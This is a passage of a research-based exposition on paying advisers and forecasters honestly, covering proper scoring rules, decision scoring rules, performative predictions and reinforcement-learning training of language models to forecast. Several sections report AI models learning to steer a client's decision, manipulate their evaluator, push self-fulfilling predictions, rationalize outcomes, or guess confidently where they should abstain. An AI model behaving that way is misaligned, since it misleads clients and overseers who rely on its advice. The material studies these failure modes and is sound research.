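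Each expert assessed four offenders using two standard measures of risk. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. *Predicting Sexual Crime*, also from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the difference was much larger on the measure that left more to the expert's judgement.

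Because the experts were randomly assigned to a side, the experiment is good evidence that working for a side changes experts' opinions. That effect is allegiance, and it may come from wanting to help the client or hoping for more work. Neither group's pay depended on a verdict, so the experiment cannot show how much further a success fee would change their opinions.

Some forensic laboratories may offer a closer test. Big Think reports that laboratories in parts of the United States receive money when their findings lead to guilty verdicts, and that a paper attributes a great deal of bias to this arrangement. Researchers could measure the effect of the payment by sending identical samples to these laboratories and to others with fixed budgets.

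The case for banning success fees for witnesses and auditors therefore rests mainly on the incentive to give a false opinion, without direct measurements of how often people would give one. The evidence on lawyers is stronger because researchers can count the cases lawyers refuse, the hours they work and the days they take to settle. Similar evidence on witnesses is hard to collect where the bans work, because few experts there receive success fees.

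## Advisers paid by how the client's decision turns out

A company deciding which product to launch might ask a consultant which one to choose and how likely it is to succeed. The company launches the recommended product and sees how it sells, but never learns how the others would have sold. It wants to pay the consultant in a way that makes both the recommendation and the prediction honest. Unlike a weather forecaster, the consultant can choose which predictions get tested, by recommending one product over another.

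### How an accuracy score corrupts advice

Suppose one product has a 60% chance of succeeding and another has a 5% chance, and the consultant receives the Brier reward for predicting whether the recommended product succeeds. With honest predictions, the expected Brier loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first product and 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05, for the second. The consultant can therefore expect a higher reward for recommending the product that will almost certainly fail and accurately predicting its failure.

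The company could instead ask for a prediction about every option and make its own choice, but this gives advisers a new opportunity to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Experts forecast in turn, and each is rewarded by how much their forecast for the chosen option improves on the accuracy of the previous one. The latest forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

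If this expert reports honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they haven't improved the wind forecast. If the expert says wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to profit from correcting the solar forecast. The lie about wind doesn't reduce the expert's pay because nobody finds out how wind would have done.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analysed this problem in 2010 for a client who always chooses the action with the highest predicted chance of success. They showed that no payment rule can make honesty strictly best for every prediction, because the client never sees what the rejected actions would have produced. In *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (2011), Chen and Kash describe a weaker goal of making honesty strictly best for the chosen action and leaving the adviser nothing to gain by lying about the others.

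*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) reports that Othman and Sandholm proved even the weaker goal impossible for a single expert if the rule is symmetric, meaning it treats all outcomes alike. A rule that encourages good advice has to favour success, but the Brier score is symmetric, so an expert earns as much from a certain failure as from a certain success, and more than from a probable success.

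### Rewarding the advice and the prediction together

Let *u* be 1 if the product succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *m* be the predicted chance of success. Chen and Kash give a rule that pays 2*mu* − *m*². If the true chance is *μ*, the expected payment is

2*mμ* − *m*² = *μ*² − (*m* − *μ*)².

The last term is zero only when the prediction is honest, so an honest consultant expects a reward of *μ*². This increases with the chance of success, so the consultant also does best by recommending the product most likely to succeed. The expected reward is 0.36 for the 60% product and only 0.0025 for the 5% product.

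For a result that is either 1 or 0, the rule is the same as the Brier reward plus a bonus of 1 for success. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) also combine a payment based on the client's utility with a proper score, and note that the score needs suitable scaling. If the Brier reward counted double in this example, an honest consultant would expect −0.08 from a product with a 40% chance of success and 0 from one certain to fail, and would therefore recommend the one certain to fail.

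The rule also works when *u* is an amount of money or some other measure of the client's utility and *m* is its predicted average, as long as no average is negative. Otherwise, a project expected to lose $3 million would earn the consultant more than one expected to gain $1 million, because (−3)² is greater than 1². The client can avoid this by measuring every result relative to the worst possible one.

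### Selling the adviser shares in the project

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer identify what all such payment rules have in common. They call a rule a proper decision scoring rule if recommending the best action and honestly predicting its result maximizes the expert's expected payment.

They prove that, besides the recommendation, such a rule can give a strict incentive to report only the result's expected utility. Suppose one product earns $50 for certain and another is equally likely to earn $100 or nothing. If the consultant expected a higher payment for recommending the first because its result is easier to predict, the expected payment would still be higher if the second earned slightly more on average, and the consultant would recommend the wrong product. The client therefore cannot strictly reward an honest report of how widely the results might vary without distorting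 the recommendation.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that every proper rule amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's project. Each share pays, for example, $1 per unit of the client's utility. The client sets a schedule of rising prices that does not depend on the recommended action, and the expert buys shares until the next one costs more than it is worth.

Under the rule 2*mu* − *m*², the consultant buys 2*m* shares for a total of *m*², and the price of the next share is always half the number already bought. A consultant who thinks success is 60% likely values each share at 0.60, and so stops buying at 1.2 shares, when the price reaches 0.60. These shares cost 0.36 and pay 0.72 on average, for an expected profit of 0.36. The number of shares reveals the consultant's belief, much as the size of a Kelly bet does. Owning the shares gives the consultant a reason to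 recommend the best product.

The simplest proper rule pays the consultant a fixed share of the result. It also makes the recommendation honest, but the payment does not depend on the prediction, so the consultant loses nothing by saying 99%. The table compares the three payments, using a fixed share of 10%.

| Payment | Expected from the 60% product | Expected from the 5% product | Cost of predicting 80% when the chance is 60% |
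|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Fixed 10% share | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 2*mu* − *m*² | 0.36 | 0.0025 | 0.04 |

A fixed share is enough for a client who only needs to know which product to choose. It can also be useful alongside the rule 2*mu* − *m*² when every option is poor. Under that rule alone, a product with a 10% chance is worth only 0.0075 more to the consultant than one with a 5% chance. Adding a free 10% share raises the difference to 0.0125 without changing the best prediction.

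These rules can be expensive because the client pays for good prospects as well as for new information. If everyone already knows that the best product has a 60% chance, a consultant who merely confirms it still expects to be paid 0.36. In a prediction market, by contrast, a trader who agrees with the current price earns nothing on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a client with several experts cannot generally pay them according to how much their reports change the client's beliefs. They suggest setting each expert's payment in advance, according to how valuable that expert's information is likely to be.

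They also conclude that no expert should be able to sell the project short, which means betting on its failure. An expert with such a bet would have a reason to recommend a bad action.

### Learning about the rejected options

Chen and colleagues prove that a client who wants honest predictions about every option must choose at random, with some chance of picking each option, and adjust the scores for those chances. For example, the company could launch the product that looks best 99% of the time and the other product 1% of the time, then divide the Brier score by the probability of the launch that took place. The rare launches then count 100 times as much, which exactly offsets their rarity. The consultant's expected loss from honest predictions is 0.24 + 0.0475, or about 0.29, whichever product looks better, so steering the choice gains nothing. But the company launches the product that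 looks worse about 1% of the time, and the payment for those launches can be enormous. Hudson adds that people often cannot commit to taking a terrible action, even rarely.

Hudson proposes scoring two or more predictors against each other instead. Each receives their accuracy score minus the average of the others' scores. For each action, the client believes the most favourable prediction. Suppose one predictor falsely says that the 60% product has no chance, to steer the client to the 5% product. An honest rival says 60%, so the client still launches the better product, and the liar's expected Brier loss is 0.60 against the rival's 0.24. Even if the steering worked, it would not help the liar, because both predictors would find the 5% product equally easy to predict. Hudson proves that, among symmetric rules, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can achieve the weaker goal that Othman and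 Sandholm showed is impossible for one expert.

Hudson tested the idea by training small models in an artificial world with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. The training updates accounted for how each prediction affected a simulated client's choice, so the models could learn to steer that choice. With ordinary accuracy scoring, the models became very accurate about the actions the client chose, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the client's utility levelled off. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions improved and the client's utility kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced steering in models that had already learned it.

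The experiment shows that a model rewarded for accuracy can learn to give corrupt advice, though Hudson deliberately made steering easy to learn. Removing the part of the update that ran through the client's choice also reduced steering. The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities, which real advisers rarely do.

### Advisers with something else to gain

The share-based rules assume that the expert cares only about the payment. If the maker of the 5% product secretly offers the consultant a commission worth 0.40, the consultant earns 0.4025 on average by recommending that product, compared with 0.36 for recommending the better one.

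*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies a simpler version of this problem, in which the decision does not affect the event being forecast. A mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is above a threshold. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if the mayor rents it. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 40%. Reporting just over 50% lowers the forecaster's expected Brier reward by about 0.01, so the forecaster gains by lying if the kickback is worth more than that.

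Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster a proper score, plus compensation for the lost kickback whenever the honest forecast leads to the park. The mayor must therefore know what the kickback is worth. If the compensation is 0.01 too low, the forecaster still gains by lying, but only when they believe the chance of rain is less than 10 percentage points below the threshold. The mayor is nearly indifferent between the venues in that range, so the harm is limited. Boutilier also derives general bounds on the misreport and the client's loss, and suggests making the score more sensitive to errors near the points where the client's decision changes.

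*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) considers paid advice from language models, where the same report may influence both the client's decision and the evaluation that determines the payment. For instance, a provider could recommend its own plan for moving a company's software and then persuade the evaluator that the move had gone well. Della Penna argues that the evaluation should rest on evidence the adviser did not write, such as hidden tests or later audits.

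Della Penna also proves how much the incentive to be honest can weaken when the adviser can influence the evaluation. Suppose the payment varies by up to $1,000, and the adviser's influence can shift the probability of any verdict by up to 5 percentage points. Honesty's advantage over lying can then shrink by as much as 2 × $1,000 × 0.05 = $100. Raising all the payments can outweigh a fixed outside interest such as a commission, but it does not help here, because the possible gain from influencing the verdict rises in proportion.

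### Advisers who dislike risk

*Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) points out that a client choosing a scoring rule should in principle find out the expert's attitude to risk, which is difficult in practice.

Suppose the consultant has the square-root utility used earlier for laboratory subjects, and receives a fixed fee of 1 plus 2*mu* − *m*². A consultant who believes the product has a 60% chance of success does best by predicting about 50%, because a lower prediction means buying fewer shares, which makes the payment less risky. The recommendation stays honest, since success always pays more than failure and the consultant therefore still wants the client to choose the product with the better chance.

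With more than two possible results, a consultant's dislike of risk can distort the recommendation as well. Suppose one product earns $50 for certain and another has a 60% chance of earning $100 and otherwise earns nothing. A client who cares about the average prefers the second, which earns $60 on average. A consultant who has square-root utility and receives a fixed share of the result prefers the first, because 0.6 × √100 = 6 is less than √50 ≈ 7.1. Paying in lottery tickets, as Hossain and Okui did, would in principle solve both problems if the worst and best possible results are known.

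### Predictions that change the result

A prediction can also affect the result directly, even after the client has chosen an action. Suppose shops stock more of a product when the consultant is optimistic, so its chance of success is 50% plus a tenth of the stated prediction. A prediction of 55.6% would be accurate, because it would produce a 55.6% chance. But under 2*mu* − *m*², the consultant earns the most on average by predicting 62.5%, which raises the true chance to only 56.3%.

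Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this problem is general. When predictions affect outcomes, the prediction with the highest expected score is usually not an accurate one. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate. But the system gets its best expected Brier score by predicting a run with certainty, which helps cause one by raising its probability to about 95%. The expected loss is then 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the accurate prediction of 10%.

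A weaker influence can still produce large errors. If raising a prediction by 10 percentage points raises the true chance by 2 points, the prediction with the best expected Brier score can be wrong by up to 10 points. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no questions, a specially designed score can make this error as small as the client likes if the influence is limited. But such a score must penalize errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

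Another approach is to ask for predictions that depend on how people respond. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads the government to impose social distancing, which prevents those cases. If a forecast above 50% always triggers distancing and distancing always works, no single forecast can be accurate. A forecaster can still accurately predict what would happen with distancing and without it. But if the government uses these forecasts to choose a policy, the forecaster again has a reason to steer the government towards the more predictable policy.

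Developers can avoid rewarding this influence by treating the outcomes as fixed when they update the model's predictions. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated updates of this kind can lead to accurate predictions under suitable conditions. In the bank example, the model could settle on either 10% or 90%, depending on where it started. Both predictions would be accurate, but a bank run would be far more likely under one than the other.

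## Language models trained to forecast on how events resolved

A language model usually can't affect the elections, court rulings or company results it forecasts, so a developer can score its predictions without the complications of advice that changes the outcome. The developer asks for a probability, finds out what happened, and rewards the model with a strictly proper score. Because standard training is risk-neutral, the model should learn to report the probability it believes. Experiments since 2025 mostly support this, but models trained with one widely used algorithm learned to claim near-certainty even though the score penalized them for it.

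### A small model trained on prediction-market questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet real money on events. They started with 10,000 yes-or-no questions that had already resolved. For each, they picked a random date when the market was open and gave the model the question and news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned in writing and ended with a probability. Its reward was the negative of the Brier score. If it gave no valid probability, it received −1, the lowest possible reward. In later runs they added about 100,000 questions that a program had generated.

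Training on past events avoids waiting for new ones to resolve, but the answers can leak. All 1,265 test questions dated from after the last training question had resolved, and the researchers used another model to find and remove questions whose headlines gave away the result. They also showed the model each training question only once, because repeated passes taught it what had happened instead of how to forecast.

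Choosing only resolved questions can also bias a dataset toward events that happened. For example, 100 markets might each ask whether a different event will happen by December. If 30 of the events happen, 20 of them before July, a researcher who collects the resolved questions in July will find only those 20, all answered yes. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions that were originally due to close by the time they built the test set.

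The researchers compared four training methods. Standard GRPO, which they ran with groups of four answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the answer's advantage, and training favours answers with positive advantages. Modified GRPO leaves out the division. ReMax also leaves it out, and subtracts a learned estimate of the reward instead of the group's average. The fourth method, direct preference optimization, learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

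The table shows how the best trained models did on the test questions. A missing forecast received a Brier score of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original 14B model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training made the small model more accurate and better calibrated. It did at least as well as o1, a much larger reasoning model from 2024, although only the ReMax version's lead in accuracy was statistically significant. Neither trained model came close to the market's accuracy.

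The model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% for modified GRPO. When forecasting whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during an appearance with the French president, it wrote that the probability was "almost zero" and then reported zero. Extreme forecasts aren't necessarily wrong, since some events are nearly certain. The division is the likely cause of the difference between the two methods, because they used the same starting model, reward and other settings.

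Without it, the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese in mid-sentence or wrote gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for both problems and for leaving out an explanation. With the penalties and the larger set of questions, 13.1% of forecasts fell in the extreme ranges.

### Profits that nobody rewarded

Turtel and colleagues also simulated a bet on every test question, buying one share of "yes" if the model's forecast was above the market price and one share of "no" if it was below. They added a cent to each price for fees, and a winning share paid $1. Bets based on the ReMax forecasts cost $433 and made a profit of $52, while those based on the modified GRPO forecasts cost $428 and made $54. Bets based on o1's forecasts made $39. The ReMax and GRPO models were rewarded for accuracy during training, not for profit.

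A model can profit against a market that forecasts better than it does. Suppose the true chance is 60%, the market price is 50 cents and the model forecasts 75%. The model's error is larger than the market's, but the model still buys the right side. Nearly all of the ReMax profit came from questions that the market priced between 40 and 60 cents, where the bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When the price was close to 0 or 100 cents, betting against the market did no better than chance.

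A one-share bet, like a capped stake, shows only whether a forecast is above or below the market price. The profits are therefore evidence that the model was often on the right side of the price, but not that its forecasts had the right degree of confidence.

### How a proper score can train overconfidence

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, traced the overconfidence to the division by the spread. In a simple example, an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a model samples two answers, 0.70 and 0.99, each rewarded with its logarithmic score.

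| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for reporting 0.70 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Score for reporting 0.99 | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.39 |
| Advantage of 0.70, average subtracted | −0.17 | +1.70 | +0.39 |
| Advantage of 0.70, also divided by the spread | −1 | +1 | −0.40 |

The honest report of 0.70 scores about 0.78 better on average than a report of 0.99. It loses by a little when the event happens and wins by a lot when it does not. Subtracting the pair's average score keeps these proportions, so training still favours 0.70. Dividing by the spread of the pair's scores makes every win and loss the same size. The 0.99 report then wins one unit 70% of the time and loses one unit 30% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.40, while the honest report's is −0.40. Training now favours 0.99, even though the scoring rule is proper.

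With only two answers, standard GRPO is in effect a forecasting contest in which the better score wins and the margin doesn't matter. Larger groups preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between answers to one question, but not the fact that those gaps were much larger when the event didn't happen.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive what the standard update aims for when the group is large. It behaves as if the chance of each outcome were proportional to

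*p*ₖ/σₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the chance of outcome *k* given the evidence the model has, and σₖ is the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs. (A tiny constant that prevents division by zero is left out here.) An outcome that produces widely spread rewards therefore counts for less than it should.

For a yes-or-no event, the formula has a simple consequence once the model's reports cluster around some number *q*. A small change in the report changes the reward in proportion to 1 − *q* if the event happens and to *q* if it doesn't, multiplied in both cases by the curvature of the score. The curvature cancels, and the update aims for a report with odds of

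*p*/(1 − *p*) × *q*/(1 − *q*).

When the true chance and the current reports are both 70%, the update's target odds are 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.4, or a report of 84%. Once the reports reach 84%, the target becomes 93%, and after that 97%. The reports keep rising towards 100% without settling at any point before it, or falling towards zero if the event's chance is below one half.

Since the curvature cancels, replacing the logarithmic score with the Brier score doesn't remove the bias. Bereket and Leskovec found a similar pattern when they estimated the updates under a Brier reward. They also found almost no bias when a model's reports were scattered evenly between 0 and 1, because the rewards then vary equally whether or not the event happens. Early training can therefore move reports towards the true probability before later training moves them past it.

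The bias can take other forms when a question has more than two possible answers. If three outcomes have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and rewards vary twice as much under the first as under the others, the update pushes the forecast towards about 33%, 40% and 27%. This would flatten the forecast and make the second outcome the favourite. Ye and colleagues conclude that the division can sharpen a forecast, flatten it or shift probability between outcomes, depending on how much rewards vary under each one.

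### Tests on simulated events and gene experiments

Real events happen only once, so nobody can look up the true chance that a forecaster should have reported. Bereket and Leskovec avoided this problem by simulating 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen rate of "yes" answers. Their minimal model learned which number from 0.01 to 0.99 to report for each category, using the logarithmic score as its reward.

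They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on real biological experiments that used the gene-editing technology CRISPR to reduce the activity of one gene at a time. The model had to give the probability that this would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in other genes. They tested it on genes that had not appeared in training.

Both experiments compared standard GRPO with three alternatives: GRPO without the division; RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group; and PPO, which subtracts an estimate from a second learned model.

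| Method | ECE, simulated | ECE, genes | Accuracy, simulated | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

In the simulation, standard GRPO ended with a forecast of 99% for every category whose true rate was above one half and 1% for every category below it, as the odds formula predicts. The size of the error also fits, since rates spread evenly between 50% and 100% average 75%, which puts a forecast of 99% off by about 24 points on average.

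The accuracy columns count a forecast as right if it is on the correct side of 50%, and by that measure the four methods are nearly identical. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. In the gene experiment, the reward on separate validation questions began to fall early in the standard GRPO run, so the algorithm was making the model worse at what the reward measured.

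Many training algorithms "clip" their updates, which limits how far one batch of answers can change the model. Bereket and Leskovec also ruled out clipping as the cause of the overconfidence, because calibration in the simulation was almost the same with no clipping, ordinary clipping and very strict clipping. Clipping may still cause other kinds of overconfidence. In *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) attribute to clipping a pattern in mathematics training, where the probabilities a model gives to its own next words rise towards 100% in right and wrong answers alike. Those probabilities measure how strongly the model favours its wording, and it never states them to a user.

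### Larger models and live questions

Several later projects dropped the division and got good results with larger models. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions that a program wrote from news articles. A separate model with access to later news decided how each question had resolved. The reward was the logarithmic score, and the update only subtracted the group's average. The researchers tested the trained model on 500 new questions of the same kind and 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus.

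| Model | Brier, generated questions | ECE, generated questions | Brier, Metaculus | ECE, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.243 | 0.173 | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| The same, median of seven forecasts | 0.248 | 0.186 | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.198 | 0.060 | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.211 | 0.191 |

Before training, the model's Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%, and its logarithmic score was slightly worse than that strategy's. Taking the median of seven forecasts didn't improve its calibration, so random variation between answers wasn't the only problem. After training, it beat a model with seven times as many parameters that hadn't had this training.

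*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, published in March 2026 by Mantic, a developer of forecasting systems, describes a similar project with a 120-billion-parameter model and about 10,000 questions. Mantic also left out the division, but chose the Brier score because training was more stable than with the logarithmic score. One likely reason is that a single bad answer is less likely to dominate an update under the Brier score. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.1% is penalized ten times as much as a forecast of 50% under the logarithmic score, but only four times as much under the Brier score.

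On Metaculus questions, Mantic's training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. Always forecasting 50% would score 0, and perfect foresight would score 100.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed the risk of leaked answers by training models in real time. Each evening, its system collects 500 questions about events due to resolve the next day. A model searches the web and gives a probability for each. A day later, the system looks up the results and updates the model, using the negative of the Brier score as the reward. The researchers trained three small models this way for eight days, then tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier score and expected calibration error all generally improved as training went on.

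The improvement in calibration is a little surprising, because Han and colleagues cite the original version of GRPO and don't mention removing the division. If they kept it, eight days may have been too short for the bias to outweigh what the models were learning. Some of the improvement might also come from learning to find and repeat betting odds, since the models could visit prediction markets and betting sites during their searches. Han and colleagues leave this question open. The system also discarded the questions that had no available result at the scheduled time, which were about 36% of the total. If many of these were about postponed or cancelled events, the models learned how often things happen only among events that go ahead on schedule.

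### What a model learns from a single result

A question about a particular election resolves only once, and the result may be a fluke. A model might give four sampled answers of 40%, 55%, 70% and 90% when the evidence justifies 55%. If the event happens, the 90% answer gets the highest reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat everything in it, including the reasoning. This does little lasting harm to the model's probabilities, because training lowers them again when similar events don't happen. But training may never correct an argument that fits only one election, because the argument may never come up again.

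In their August 2026 survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues warn that rewarding a single result can teach a model to rationalize, writing arguments that would explain what happened instead of weighing the evidence available at the time. A model could become better calibrated this way while its explanations became less trustworthy. The warning is plausible, but ordinary measures of calibration can't test it because they assess only the final forecast.

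Yes-or-no questions also make it easy to earn reward without much skill. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, point out that this is easier in forecasting than in other kinds of reinforcement learning. A guess about an event is often right, whereas a guess at a hard mathematics problem is almost always wrong. Xu and colleagues add that training on outcomes alone may encourage a model to ignore the details of a case and report the base rate, which is how often such questions resolve "yes".

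Mantic's results indicate how well a forecaster could score using only a base rate. In the previous round of the tournament, 18.8% of comparable questions had resolved "yes". A forecaster who reported 18.8% for every question would have scored 22.3, about half the trained model's 45.8. Both the trained model and the untrained one had learned more than the base rate.

Scoring the model against a probability rather than the outcome is one way to reduce the role of luck. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) used the market price as the correct answer for 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions. If the price is 70 cents, the reward for reporting *q* is 0.7 ln *q* + 0.3 ln(1 − *q*), whatever happens later. In the pair of answers discussed above, the report of 0.70 would now always get −0.61 and the report of 0.99 would always get −1.39. The honest answer always scores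 higher, so dividing by the spread no longer favours the wrong one. However, the highest-scoring report is now the market price, even when that price is wrong, so a model whose own estimate differs gets a higher reward by hiding the difference.

### Better beliefs or better reports

Ye and colleagues distinguish improving the information available to a model from improving how well its forecasts reflect that information. For example, all the news available on a given date might justify a forecast of 80%, while the articles the model found justify 70% and the model outputs 90%. Better searching would close the gap between 80% and 70%, and better reporting would close the one between 70% and 90%. They prove that a strictly proper reward penalizes both gaps.

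The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air to search an archive of dated news and forecast the same 1,028 events at several points before each one resolved. On questions from March to May 2026, its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. Its Brier score, which here adds up the squared errors for all the possible outcomes, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Spreading the probability evenly over the outcomes would have scored 0.771. The researchers also swapped roles between models, so that one gathered the evidence and another used it to make the forecast, and found that training had improved both skills. When they restored the division by the spread, the probability forecasts got worse but the accuracy of the top choice hardly changed, much as in the gene experiment.

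Other findings suggest that models are often worse at reporting probabilities than at estimating them. Xu and colleagues describe research in which probabilities read from a model's internal activity were better calibrated than the ones the model wrote down. Many of the forecasts were also largely settled before the written reasoning began. If so, training may help partly by getting a model to state forecasts it already had the information to make.

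A developer could improve calibration more easily by leaving the model alone and correcting its probabilities afterwards. If events that a model rates at 90% happen 75% of the time, a simple program can replace 90% with 75%. Xu and colleagues report that one such correction method, which also takes the text into account, outperformed models trained specifically to forecast. They call for comparisons that give both approaches the same data and computing power. Until researchers make these comparisons, it's hard to know how much of the improvement in calibration required reinforcement learning.

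### Calibration on new kinds of question

*Future-as-Label* provides the most direct evidence on whether calibration carries over to questions unlike those in training. Training on machine-written questions cut the expected calibration error (ECE) on human-written Metaculus questions by about half, from 0.218 to 0.104. On questions like those in training, ECE fell by about two thirds, to 0.060. Part of the difference between the two sets is noise, because the Metaculus set is smaller. With questions divided evenly into ten groups, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would by chance show an ECE of about 0.06 on the 293 Metaculus questions and about 0.05 on the 500 generated ones. The result on the generated questions is therefore close to what perfect calibration would produce, but some real miscalibration probably remains on Metaculus. Accuracy carried over fully, since the Brier score improved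 more on the Metaculus questions than on the generated ones.

FutureWorld's models improved in most subject areas. They also improved on multiple-choice and numerical questions, although they had trained only on giving probabilities for yes-or-no questions. This is evidence that forecasting skill carries over to other formats, but calibration on those formats is untested because they required only an answer, without a probability.

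Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, departed further from the usual format by training models on questions such as who will win an office, where the model must name the answer itself and state its confidence. The gains in calibration extended to tests of science and factual knowledge unrelated to forecasting, which would be hard to explain if the models had only memorized base rates for news questions. However, *Curating the Future*, a later version of the work, reports that training on the automatically generated questions made performance worse until the researchers filtered them carefully.

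All these tests used questions from within months of the training data or from established question sets. Xu and colleagues list calibration under changed conditions among the field's main open problems. Even a perfectly candid model will apply the outcome frequencies from its training questions in settings where they no longer hold.

The gene experiment shows how large the resulting error could be. Bereket and Leskovec chose equal numbers of strong and weak effects, although strong effects are rare in reality. If only 5% of effects in the laboratory were strong, evidence that justified a forecast of 80% on the balanced data would justify only 17% there. A biologist who relied on the model's 80% would be badly misled, even though the model had an ECE of 0.04 and no incentive to exaggerate. The error can be corrected by telling the model the true base rate or adjusting its forecasts to match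 that rate, but only if someone knows the rate.

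## Language models rewarded only for right answers

The reward for the forecasting models in the last section depended on the probabilities they stated. Most reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) ignores stated probabilities and gives the model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this reward, a model loses nothing by guessing or by claiming to be certain of its guess.

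### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a grader gives a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". If someone asks the model for a stranger's birthday and it has no information about the date, a guess will be right about one time in 365, for an expected reward of roughly 0.003, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

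The argument applies to tests as well as training, because developers want their models to score well on the tests that customers and rivals look at. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a ten-point scale, but its instructions may still lead the grader to score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains falsehoods. On such tests, a model that admits uncertainty scores worse than an otherwise identical model that guesses.

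The errors begin before any reinforcement learning, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this imitation alone produces false statements about facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They use right-or-wrong grading to explain why later training fails to remove these errors. They offer a proof and a review of tests but no training experiment, so they show which behaviour the grading favours but not how much guessing it causes.

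Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that believes its answer has a chance *p* of being right expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose 1 point on average by answering and should abstain, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. The target has to appear in the question because no single level of caution suits every penalty. A model that answers only when it is 90% sure will lose to a bolder one on a test where wrong answers cost 1 point.

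### How often leading models guess

In November 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that gives 1 point for a right answer, subtracts 1 for a wrong answer and gives 0 for abstaining. This is Kalai's scheme with a target of 50%. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have admitted that it didn't know.

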